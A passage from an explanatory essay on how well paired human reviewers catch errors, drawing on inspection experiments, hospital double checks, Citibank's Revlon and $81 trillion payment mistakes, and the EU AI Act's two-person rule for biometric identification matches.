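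A 25% loss in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of a second person only if someone working alone finds at least about 89% of failures, assuming the two miss failures independently. If a lone person finds 80%, each member of a loafing pair finds 60%, and together they find 84%. An experiment could easily fail to detect that gain of four percentage points. If a lone person finds only half, the loafing pair finds 61%.

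Feedback did not change how far a partner's checks could replace one's own. Someone who cared only about the team's result would have had the same reason to slack with or without feedback, so these participants must also have cared about how their own work would look. A bank could use this by recording which files each reviewer opened and which errors each one caught, and telling reviewers in advance that they will see the results. The bank may have to do more to sustain the effect, because the participants were expecting feedback they had not yet received, whereas a reviewer who has seen a year of feedback may have learned that nothing follows from a bad score.

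### Checking after a colleague

Two reviewers often work in sequence, so the bank must decide whether to show the second what the first concluded. Cymek and Manzey tested both arrangements in 2022, in two experiments that Cymek describes. Participants checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks.

When the second person could not see the first one's verdicts, neither worked less than someone with sole responsibility. When the second person could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, the second person checked much less and found fewer defects. The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks, so shifting effort to where it was needed more does not explain the reduction. In both experiments, however, pairs checked more products and found more defects than one person did.

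Blinding can't fully explain the difference, because participants in the earlier experiments couldn't see their partners' findings either, and they loafed. The earlier pairs worked at the same time and the later ones in sequence, but it isn't clear why that should matter so much.

Inspectors seem to respond more to a colleague's record than to their reputation. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In another study, second inspectors looked for flaws in images of a copper component. Telling them that the first inspector was highly experienced made no difference, probably because they could see that this person had found only 66% of the flaws. This fits the idea that reviewers'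 efforts are strategic substitutes.

Cymek's own experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among Fs. The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. There were 36 targets in 320 images, and a coloured frame warned people who were taking too long.

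In the first experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks. In the second, with 57 people, they saw marks they believed were a partner's. The marks actually followed a script that showed every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
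| Targets found, marks hidden | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Targets found in last quarter, marks visible | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Seconds per image, marks visible | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| False alarms in 320 images, marks visible | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

When the marks were hidden, the pairs showed no sign of loafing. They found 71% of the targets, compared with the about 64% expected if each member had performed like someone working alone.

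When second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors did, but not significantly less than people working alone. Much of the gap arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone. In Varian's model, when the second reviewer can see the first's effort, the first is the one who slacks. The first inspectors here may have worked harder because they expected a colleague to see their marks, a motive the model leaves out.

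The second inspectors probably knew they were putting in less effort. When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, they gave an average rating of 5.2 out of 7, compared with 6.1 for first inspectors. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. They may have treated the job as a quick check of someone else's work. They also raised very few false alarms, which would suit a bank that loses good customers when reviewers object too readily.

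These results give no strong reason to prefer hiding the marks or showing them. In the last quarter of the images, pairs found 70% of targets with the marks hidden and 67% with them visible. A Dutch breast-screening study that Cymek cites found that radiologists detected slightly more cancers, but also raised slightly more false alarms, when the second could not see the first one's reading.

The scripted marks also make the second experiment's results hard to apply to real pairs. Second inspectors saw nearly perfect marks for three-quarters of the session, while the real first inspectors found fewer than half the targets. A second inspector who had seen those misses might have worked harder.

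### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

A person who checks an AI's decisions is already the second inspector, even without a human colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied this situation with 42 students, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty received boards that a robotic arm called Panda had supposedly inspected and marked. The other 22 worked alone while Panda handled a different set of boards, so both groups had seen the robot and could hear it.

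Panda's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images. In the last quarter, they left out five of the 24 defects. The students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and those who followed the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups spent the same time searching, uncovered about the same area of the boards, and reported a lot of effort.

| | Defects missed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
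| One person working alone | About 19 |
| The robot's marks, with no human check | 5 |
| The robot's marks, then a student | 1.7 |
| The robot's marks, then someone as attentive as a student working alone (calculated) | 0.8 |

Students who inspected after the robot missed twice as many of the defects it had overlooked as they would have with full attention. The robot and student together still missed far fewer defects than a student alone, so judging the system by the student's detection rate would wrongly suggest that adding the robot had made inspection worse.

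The students kept moving the window over the boards, so looking without paying attention explains this result better than a decision to save effort does. Cymek and colleagues compare it to an earlier experiment in which people opened information that would have revealed an automated system's error, failed to notice the error, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. A bank that measured only how long reviewers kept a file open would not detect this inattention.

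The cause may have been the rarity of unmarked defects rather than the robot teammate, though. Students who followed the robot had gone through 240 images without seeing an unmarked defect, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout. People tend to miss things they rarely find, whether or not they have a partner, as happens in baggage screening and mammography. If rarity was the cause, a reviewer solely responsible for an accurate AI's decisions would have the same problem.

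The evidence is also fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and the robot did not actually inspect anything. In an interview for *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023), Onnasch said that motivation tends to fall much further in longer, routine shifts with little feedback. The experiment lasted about 90 minutes and did not test this. Cymek and colleagues call for similar experiments with AI that has no physical body, which would include software that decides loan applications.

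### Two people with the same automated aid

Two people at the loan desk may rely on the same AI. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with this structure, in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in crews of two. A computerised aid told them when something needed a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right.

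On average, participants missed 1.9 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number.

This result is stronger evidence than the chemical-plant study against estimating a pair's miss rate by multiplying individual miss rates. If one student missed 1.9 of six events on average, two students working independently would both miss only about 0.6. An experiment with 48 crews and 48 individuals would probably have detected a difference between 1.9 and 0.6.

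The result isn't clear evidence of loafing, however, because Skitka did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges. The crews also had little chance to act as two separate checkers. Only the pilot could press the response buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve. A co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to get the pilot to act. The two may also have trusted the aid at the same moments.

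The aid had a large effect even on people working alone. In a companion experiment with 80 students, those with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for those without it. Students with the aid still did better over the whole session, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. In this respect, a person who joins a reviewer and an AI is more like a third checker than a second, and much of the loss of vigilance may have happened before that person joins.

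Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Students who learned about the tendency to trust automation too much obeyed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions. Those told to verify every instruction obeyed 3.3, and those with ordinary training obeyed 3.8. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. Since an explanation helped more than an order, misplaced trust seems a likelier cause of these errors than laziness. But none of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, so it would do little for a bank worried mainly about errors that nothing on the screen points to.

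### Double checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient, but *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that this reduces errors. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether patients suffered less harm.

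An Australian study shows why the question is hard to settle. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses, and found that only 1% of required double checks were independent. In more than 92% of the cases where the rules required a double check, one nurse told the other what to expect, such as the name of the drug, which researchers call a primed check.

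When a double check was compulsory, the error rate was 72 per 100 doses with the check and 71 without it. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. When a double check was optional, the rate was 29 with the check and 37 without it. Nurses may check more carefully when they choose to ask for help because they are unsure. But the study didn't assign checks at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways.

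The observers recorded what the nurses did, not how hard they concentrated, so the study can't show that either nurse loafed. Priming could explain the poor results even if both nurses were diligent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a more recent systematic review, adds interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague to the reasons nurses skip checks. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive.

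*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double-checking helped nurses detect errors planted in a simulated emergency, though many still went unnoticed. Seven of the 21 pairs who had to double-check found the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group.

A larger trial, published in March 2026, tested checks that really were independent. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals did simulated drug rounds containing planted errors. They sometimes checked alone and sometimes in pairs, with each nurse in a pair checking separately. The last column below shows what two nurses would find if each did as well as a single checker and they missed errors independently.

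| Nurses' experience | Errors found, single check | Errors found, two independent checks | Calculated for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Experienced nurses gained almost as much from a second check as calculated. Less experienced nurses found slightly fewer errors with two checks than with one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their results show that real pairs can fall far short of the calculated gain, even when the checks are independent.

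The trial also compared how well each nurse detected errors when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. Less experienced nurses found 26% more errors alone. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, the researchers attribute the lower detection in pairs to social loafing, in which people subconsciously reduce their effort. This is plausible, particularly if newer nurses expected a more capable colleague to catch whatever they missed. But the trial measured detection, which could also fall if a less experienced nurse was nervous or distracted with a colleague present.

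When the Berlin participants checked one after the other, they showed no sign of loafing as long as the second person couldn't see the first one's findings. The newer nurses found fewer errors as first checkers, even though their checks were also independent. The Berlin participants were strangers with equal experience who sat behind partitions, while nurses work with colleagues whose skill and seniority they can judge. Loan reviewers are more like the nurses, so hiding the first verdict may not keep both of a bank's reviewers attentive.

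Two independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The researchers suggest that improving single checks may be a better use of the time. In Britain, a study in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies will try out ways of reducing routine double-checking in six clinical services at three hospital trusts. It will test whether the change is workable and acceptable to staff, to prepare for a randomised trial.

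## Banking's four-eyes rule and Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment

The four-eyes rule requires at least two people to approve or verify an action before it takes effect. In a bank, a "maker" enters the transaction and a "checker" verifies it. Some banks require six eyes, with a third person giving final approval. In August 2020, three people approved a Citibank transaction that should have paid lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about $7.8 million in interest but instead sent them roughly $900 million.

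### Mistakes and fraud

Some supervisors order banks to use the rule. Nigeria's central bank gave all deposit-taking banks until the end of 2015 to adopt a maker-checker structure or face a daily penalty, according to RegAlert's summary, *Circular on Implementation of two Factor Authentication for Internal Banking Processes* (2015). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, calls for dual controls and segregation of duties in *Payment Systems*, its 2021 handbook for examiners. Segregation of duties means, for example, that the person who posts entries to an account doesn't also reconcile it.

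The Nigerian order was meant to combat fraud, especially by insiders. The OCC also cites accurate payments as a reason, as does Citi when it recommends the practice to its business clients. Citi tells them that everybody makes a mistake sooner or later and that a second pair of eyes helps to spot it.

A checker can be much better at deterring theft than at catching mistakes. If the checker looks closely at only one payment in five, chosen unpredictably, a dishonest maker who tries to steal five times has about a 67% chance of having at least one attempt closely checked, which may be enough to deter them. But an honest maker who types an extra zero doesn't know it, so fear of the checker can't prevent the mistake, and four out of five such mistakes get through. A low rate of insider theft is therefore poor evidence that checkers find errors. At the loan desk, where reviewers are looking for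 an AI system's mistakes, only the ability to catch mistakes matters.

Software can enforce part of the rule. Oracle's *Maker*, a documentation page for its banking software, describes a system in which another user has to authorise every operation. This ensures that a second person approves the operation, but not that they check it carefully. Citi lets clients require up to nine levels of approval for large or sensitive payments. If nine people each missed 20% of errors independently, only about one error in two million would get past them all, but the Revlon payment is a good reason to doubt that estimate.

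### How the payment went wrong

Citibank was the administrative agent for a large loan to Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. The account of what happened inside the bank comes mainly from a February 2021 opinion by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the dispute that followed.

Some of the lenders were giving up their share of the loan as part of another deal with Revlon, and Citibank had to pay interest to all of them. In Flexcube, the bank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders, and the principal would go to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank.

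To divert the principal, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", as the bank's manual explained. The maker filled in only the "principal" field, so Flexcube sent the principal to the lenders along with the interest, using Citibank's own money.

The maker and the checker worked in India for Wipro, an outsourcing company, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. The checker reviewed the entry and emailed the approver that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The approver replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to "wash".

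As the checker completed the transaction, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds "will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The checker clicked "yes". The warning didn't give the amount, and since the team meant to send interest out of the bank, the checker would have expected the same warning on a correct transaction.

The team discovered the mistake the next day, when reviewing the previous day's transactions. The approver at first thought Flexcube had malfunctioned and warned colleagues about it.

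### Why three people missed the same error

The best-supported explanation is that the maker, the checker and the approver all misunderstood the software. Furman found that each believed filling in the "principal" field was enough. The approver first blamed the program, as you would expect of someone who thought they had followed the procedure correctly. A fourth person who had learned the procedure the same way would have added little.

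The later checks may also have copied the maker's reasoning. The email asking for approval included a note that the principal was going to the wash account, so the approver received the conclusion along with the request. The primed checks in the Sydney hospital study had the same weakness. But the approver already held the mistaken belief and might have given the same approval without the note.

The design of the check probably mattered more than the wording of the email. All three people checked the entry against their own understanding of the procedure. Comparing the total about to leave the bank with the interest due would have revealed the error even to someone who misunderstood the fields, because the total was more than a hundred times the interest.

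The remaining explanation is that each person relied on the others. The approver may well have been reassured that two people had already handled the entry, and the checker may have been reassured that a senior manager would look at it afterwards. But calling this free-riding would require evidence that somebody looked less carefully because of the others, and Furman made no such finding. A single transaction also provides no comparison with how the same people behaved when they worked alone.

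Still, the misunderstanding doesn't rule out a lack of effort, because any of the three could have opened the manual. They may have left that to one another, or they may have been sure they were right. Someone who feels sure has little reason to check, even when working alone. In the loan example, a minute of checking takes effort worth 80 cents to a reviewer, and a missed error costs them $5,000. A reviewer who thinks there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the decision is wrong expects to lose 50 cents by not checking, so even a minute of checking seems like a waste.

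Making one of the three reviewers solely responsible might have helped if they had been free-riding. But if they were sincerely mistaken, that person would have made the same payment, and the bank would have done better to change what the reviewers saw. A warning that showed the payment amount would have been an easy first step.

### The lenders who kept the money

Citibank asked for the money back. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of investment managers who had received more than $500 million refused. They argued that the bank had paid exactly what Revlon owed, and that they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would make such a bad mistake.

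Furman ruled for these lenders under the "discharge for value" doctrine, which roughly lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if the creditor didn't know about the mistake. The Second Circuit overturned the decision in September 2022 in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022). Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports that all three judges agreed, and that one reason was that the loan wasn't due for another three years. The lenders were also on "inquiry notice", meaning the circumstances were suspicious enough that they should have asked about the payment, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022).

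The lenders' argument resembles reviewers' mistake of trusting a colleague's check too much. They treated the bank's reputation for care as evidence that this payment was intentional. That would often be a sensible inference, since large banks rarely send $900 million by accident. But it was also unusual for a struggling company to repay early, and with so much money at stake, a phone call to check would have taken little effort.

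The first ruling alarmed other banks. Loeb & Loeb describe how agents on other loans began adding contract clauses that require lenders to return mistaken payments. These clauses reduce a bank's expected loss from an error but don't make the error easier to catch. The smaller loss may even weaken the bank's reason to pay for careful checking.

Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that the bank needed to automate, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Automation could have prevented this mistake, for instance by rejecting an entry with only one of the three fields filled in, but someone would first have had to anticipate that error.

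### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The *Financial Times*, which revealed the error in February 2025, reported that an employee had used a little-known backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros that the employee was supposed to delete.

A payments employee missed the $81 trillion error, and so did a second official whose job was to check the transaction before the bank processed it. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment, and reversing the payment took several more hours. No money left the bank. According to a spokesperson cited in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), a payment of that size could not have gone through, and other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving.

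Misunderstanding the software is a less convincing excuse here. A Revlon reviewer had to know an obscure rule about three fields to see that the entry was wrong, but anyone who read the figure of $81 trillion, more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500, should have seen that it was absurd. The second official probably either didn't look at the amount or didn't take it in.

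That still doesn't establish free-riding. The official may have trusted the first employee, but may also have been rushed, unfamiliar with the backup screen or bored by a long run of correct payments. An adviser to banks Lake interviewed suggested that the cause might be gaps in training, badly set alert thresholds or a culture of complacency. The published accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

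The third employee caught the error through a different kind of check from the first two. Fortune (2025) reports that this employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Balances show the effects of an entry, so someone checking them doesn't need to follow the maker's reasoning. A third person looking at the same screen as the first two might also have missed the error, so the employee's success doesn't necessarily support adding a third reviewer who repeats the same check.

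The Revlon team also found its mistake by reviewing completed transactions, but the money had already been sent. Checks on results are less likely to repeat the maker's error, but they come later, so a bank needs a way to hold the payment until the check is done or reverse it afterward.

Neither case shows how often the four-eyes rule works, because a payment that a checker corrects in time doesn't make the news. Lake reports that Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Ten near misses could remain after checkers caught 99% of about 1,000 such errors or half of about 20, so the count doesn't measure how well they check. The fall from 13 to 10 is also small enough to be chance.

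### What banks record about each checker

Banks usually know who approved a payment. The Reserve Bank of India's *Master Direction on Information Technology Governance, Risk, Controls and Assurance Practices* (2023) requires audit trails for every application that can affect critical or sensitive information. The trails must be detailed enough to serve as forensic evidence and to stop people from denying what they did. Such a trail can prove that a checker clicked "approve" at 5:40 p.m., but not that the checker read the amount. The audit trail requirements also don't include any measure of how many errors checkers find.

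American examiners look at both the paperwork and the quality of the controls. The OCC's questionnaire on internal controls covers whether a bank has dual controls and whether documents show that managers signed off on each day's activities. None of the questions in that part is about how many mistakes the second person catches. Elsewhere in the handbook, however, the OCC tells examiners to judge whether controls are effective and work as designed, and to sample transactions that involved manual intervention. It also says reports to a bank's management may include near misses and analyses of their causes.

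Another set of examination procedures, *Tier II Examination Objectives and Procedures*, similarly has examiners find out whether an independent employee reviews payment orders, and whether the bank has documented its losses, the reasons for them and what it did to prevent more. So in these documents, regulators ask examiners to judge whether the second check works, but don't require banks to report a detection rate.

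In guidance on the checks managers perform over financial reporting, the Center for Audit Quality (2019) summarises a 2013 alert from the US audit regulator. Confirming that somebody signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. An auditor should also examine what the reviewer did to find and investigate significant differences, and what they concluded. For the Revlon payment, this would mean asking the approver which numbers they had compared, because the email saying that it looked good showed only that they had signed off.

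A bank could roughly estimate each checker's detection rate from records it may already have. Suppose one checker sends 60 payments back for correction and approves 20 others that turn out to be wrong. That checker caught at most 75% of the errors, since some may not have surfaced yet. A second checker who sends back six payments and misses two has the same rate but looks much less active. Counting corrections alone would be unfair to the second checker, who may simply work with more careful makers.

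Mistakes would be harder to detect in lending. An incorrect payment throws off an account balance within hours, but a bad loan may take years to default, and some bad loans are repaid anyway. If the AI rejects a good applicant and the reviewers agree, the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank may never learn of the mistake.

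## The EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a two-person rule for AI systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing a face in security footage with a database of suspects. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

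Legislators wanted the rule because a wrong match can do serious harm, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73*). In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man named Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly identified him, according to Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down*.

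At the loan desk, the AI's decision stands unless a reviewer objects. Under Article 14(5), no one may act on a match until two people approve it. Reviewers who do nothing therefore can't cause a wrongful arrest, but they could cause one by approving a match without looking at it.

### Which systems the rule covers

Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as their faces or voices with a reference database. The European Commission's *Recital 17* explains that the definition depends on the system's purpose, not its technology. It covers both live identification and searches of old recordings.

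European Commission guidance gives seven examples of systems that meet the definition. In one, a broadcaster searches its archives for public figures. In another, a stadium uses its camera footage to identify offenders after an incident. The system doesn't have to operate in a public place, so a search for a burglar filmed on private property also counts.

The rule doesn't cover a face scanner at a stadium entrance, even one meant to spot banned fans, because visitors actively step in front of it. It also doesn't cover systems that let customers log in to their bank accounts, or AI that decides loan applications. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk lending systems, but not verification by a second person.

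Article 5 of the Act is much stricter about live identification by police in public places, which it bans with narrow exceptions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers only systems that perform remote biometric identification in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement.

### The exception for police and border authorities

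The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself. But Article 14(5) sets no test for what is disproportionate, so one country might exempt only urgent searches, such as one for a kidnapped child, while another exempts all police searches.

A broad exemption could remove much of the rule's effect. Three of the Commission's seven examples involve finding a burglar, a child abuser and a terrorist, which is normally police work. The Act's definition of law enforcement also includes work that others do on the authorities' behalf, so the exemption could extend to a police contractor who searches footage. The rule would still protect people whom a broadcaster or stadium operator identifies for its own purposes, but these organisations have no power to imprison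 them.

Exempt authorities would still have to meet the Act's general requirements for human oversight, but one person could meet them. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much.

### A later starting date

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, is 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the regulation also clarifies a grace period for some systems already on the market.

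The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14(5), as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Standards could still settle some of the questions it leaves open.

### What the two people have to do

The rule requires the system's provider to build in a safeguard, or to specify one for the organisation using the system, so that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match. The simplest safeguard would be software that withholds a result until two users approve it, as maker-checker software does with a payment.

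Competence and training help reviewers see errors they would otherwise miss however hard they tried. Authority matters because a junior employee who can't contradict a senior colleague will be tempted to approve whatever that colleague approved.

Both people have to confirm a match, so either can stop it. Requiring two confirmations lets fewer wrong matches through than requiring one, but it also rejects more correct ones. If each reviewer approves 20% of wrong matches and rejects 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they approve 4% of wrong matches and reject 19% of correct ones. That tradeoff is reasonable if a wrongful arrest is much worse than a lost lead.

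The recital makes the rule easy to comply with. The two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the system's operator. To avoid unnecessary burden or delay, it may be enough for the system to log their checks automatically.

Counting the operator as one of the two people who must verify a match weakens the check. The operator may have chosen the photograph, run the search and picked the candidate from a list of similar faces. In that case, only the other person is reviewing a match they did not help produce.

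Under Article 12, the logs must identify the people who verified each result. They must also record when each use of the system began and ended, which database it searched and which input led to a match. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs don't show how carefully each person checked the result.

### How the gaps affect the reviewers' effort

The word "separately" appears to rule out one joint approval, but it doesn't settle whether the second person may see the first one's answer. Slides on facial recognition cases from Courthouse Libraries BC, in Canada, list this as a question to ask about a match. In the Berlin inspection experiments, second checkers who couldn't see a colleague's findings showed no sign of loafing.

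Hiding the first answer doesn't necessarily give a self-interested reviewer more reason to check carefully. Suppose 30% of a system's proposed matches are wrong. A reviewer who checks carefully catches 80% of the wrong matches and approves all the correct ones, and each reviewer loses $100 if both approve a wrong match.

If the first reviewer is careful, 6% of proposed matches are wrong but still get that reviewer's approval. A second reviewer who can't see the first answer therefore saves an average of $4.80 by checking, which is 80% of 6% of $100. If the second reviewer sees that the first approved the match, the chance that it is wrong is about 8%, because the first has already removed most of the wrong ones. Checking then saves an average of about $6.30. If the effort of checking is worth $5, the second reviewer will check after seeing an approval but not when the first answer is hidden.

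The comparison changes if the employer judges each reviewer separately and charges them $100 for every wrong match they approve, even if their colleague stops it.

| What costs a reviewer $100 | Value of checking, first answer hidden | Value of checking after seeing an approval |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong match that gets past both | $4.80 | $6.30 |
| Any wrong match the reviewer approves | $24 | $6.30 |

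Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second and scoring each reviewer individually work best together. When the answer is hidden, the second reviewer has to watch for every wrong match, not just those the first reviewer missed. A second reviewer who can see the answer can score fairly well by copying it.

The Act doesn't require employers to score reviewers individually, and the logs it requires would be a poor basis for doing so. Both reviewers must approve a match before anyone acts on it, so if the match is wrong, their names alone can't show whether one was careless. The employer would also need to know how each reviewer judged the matches that were not confirmed, and which of those were correct. It could get some of this information by testing reviewers on pairs of photographs when it already knows whether each pair shows the same person.

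The two-person rule also doesn't require anyone to tell reviewers how accurate they were. Participants in the Berlin experiments loafed less when they expected individual feedback, so an employer that gave none would miss an inexpensive way to keep both reviewers attentive. Feedback from real cases would be incomplete, because police may never learn whether a match they rejected was correct.

Article 14(5) also does not specify which reviewer is responsible for a mistake, so an employer could penalise both, one or neither. Making one person responsible can work at the loan desk, but under Article 14(5) it might reduce the other person's confirmation to a formality, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

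The rule also leaves a gap when reviewers disagree. Read literally, it requires confirmation by at least two people but doesn't forbid an organisation from asking more people until two approve. If each person independently approves 20% of wrong matches, two reviewers together approve 4%. If the organisation can ask a third, this rises to about 10%. If it can ask up to five, it rises to 26%, which is worse than relying on one person. A regulator or court might well reject this reading, but a clear rule that one rejection ends the matter would be safer.

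### How the Dutch police confirm a match

The Dutch police already have a stricter procedure. Their system, CATCH, compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with pictures of known suspects and convicted people, and lists the most similar faces. A human expert then decides whether any could be the same person. *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (2024), a guide from the national police, describes the steps after this.

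If the expert finds a possible match, two other experts compare the photographs independently. Each fills in a form on features such as the nose, lips and ears, marking them as similar, different, impossible to see and so on. The experts then choose one of five conclusions and give their reasons. Investigators can use the result only as a lead, not as direct evidence.

The Algorithm Register's *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*, an entry in the Dutch government's list of its algorithms, adds that the experts can't see each other's results. They don't know which case they are working on or who else is examining it. An expert therefore can't use a colleague's known reliability as a reason to take less care, but still knows that someone else will examine the same photographs. Both experts can also infer that someone has already seen a resemblance, because the comparison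 would not have reached them otherwise.

| | AI Act | Dutch police |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person who ran the search be one of the two? | Yes | No |
| Can the second person see the first one's conclusion? | Not specified | No |
| What is the record of each person's work? | Their identity | A form with findings and reasons |
| Does anyone recheck a search that found no match? | Not required | Yes, a second expert |
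| What happens if the two disagree? | Not specified | Usually the more cautious conclusion stands |

The written form makes it harder to approve a match without looking, although a reviewer could still fill it in carelessly. Article 14(5) protects people from false identification but doesn't address a reviewer who lazily dismisses every candidate. In the Dutch procedure, a colleague rechecks searches that found no match and so has a chance to find one that the first reviewer missed.

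The Dutch rules also prevent police from trying new experts until they get the answer they want. If one expert finds some indications that the faces match and the other can't tell, the joint conclusion is that they can't tell. If the experts' conclusions differ widely, a manager or lead specialist looks for a procedural mistake. If they find one, two new experts repeat the comparison. Otherwise, the more cautious conclusion stands.

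### What is known about disagreement

The Dutch police publish how many faces they recognise. The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from Politie's *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*, and the 2024 figures come from Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*. All of the figures cover images from Dutch investigations.

| Year | Images submitted | Suitable for comparison | Recognised | Share of suitable images recognised |
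|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,098 | 631 | 130 | 21% |
| 2023 | 1,693 | 1,033 | 424 | 41% |
| 2024 | 2,022 | 884 | 499 | 56% |

Security Management credits a new algorithm for the rise in 2024, but the share had already doubled by the time the police introduced it at the end of 2023. Better photographs could have contributed, and experts could have become more willing to approve a match. The figures don't show how often the two experts disagreed or how many recognitions turned out to be wrong, so they aren't enough to separate these explanations.

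A test outside casework provides better evidence on disagreement. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, analysed the judgments of 57 professional examiners on 20 pairs of photographs. The examiners had up to three months and could use their own tools. They rated each pair from −3, for strong support that the photographs showed different people, to +3, for strong support that they showed the same person.

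Hahn and colleagues measured agreement between every pair of examiners, 1,596 pairs in all, with a weighted kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The average was 0.48, which counts as fair by one rule of thumb. Among 13 "super-recognizers", who have a natural talent for faces but no forensic training, it was only 0.26.

A kappa of 0.48 measures agreement beyond chance, not the share of photographs on which examiners agreed. Some of the disagreement may have been between moderate and strong support for the same answer, which wouldn't matter under a rule that requires only that both people confirm. The examiners were also accurate. Given one pair of photographs of the same person and one of different people, a typical examiner would rate the same-person pair higher about 93% of the time.

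Some disagreement is useful, since a second examiner who always agreed with the first would never catch a mistake. To estimate the second examiner's benefit, the police would need to know how often both approve the same wrong match. The rate of agreement alone can't show this, because it includes cases where both examiners are right.

### Protection or paperwork

The case for the rule is strongest when reviewers notice different things. A group of researchers who have worked with police and governments in Britain and Australia told the UK Parliament that combining the judgments of several people and algorithms gives the best accuracy. Their evidence supports using more than one reviewer, but not necessarily requiring both to approve. Averaging judgments can let one very confident reviewer outweigh another's mild doubt, whereas Article 14(5) lets the doubter prevent action on the match.

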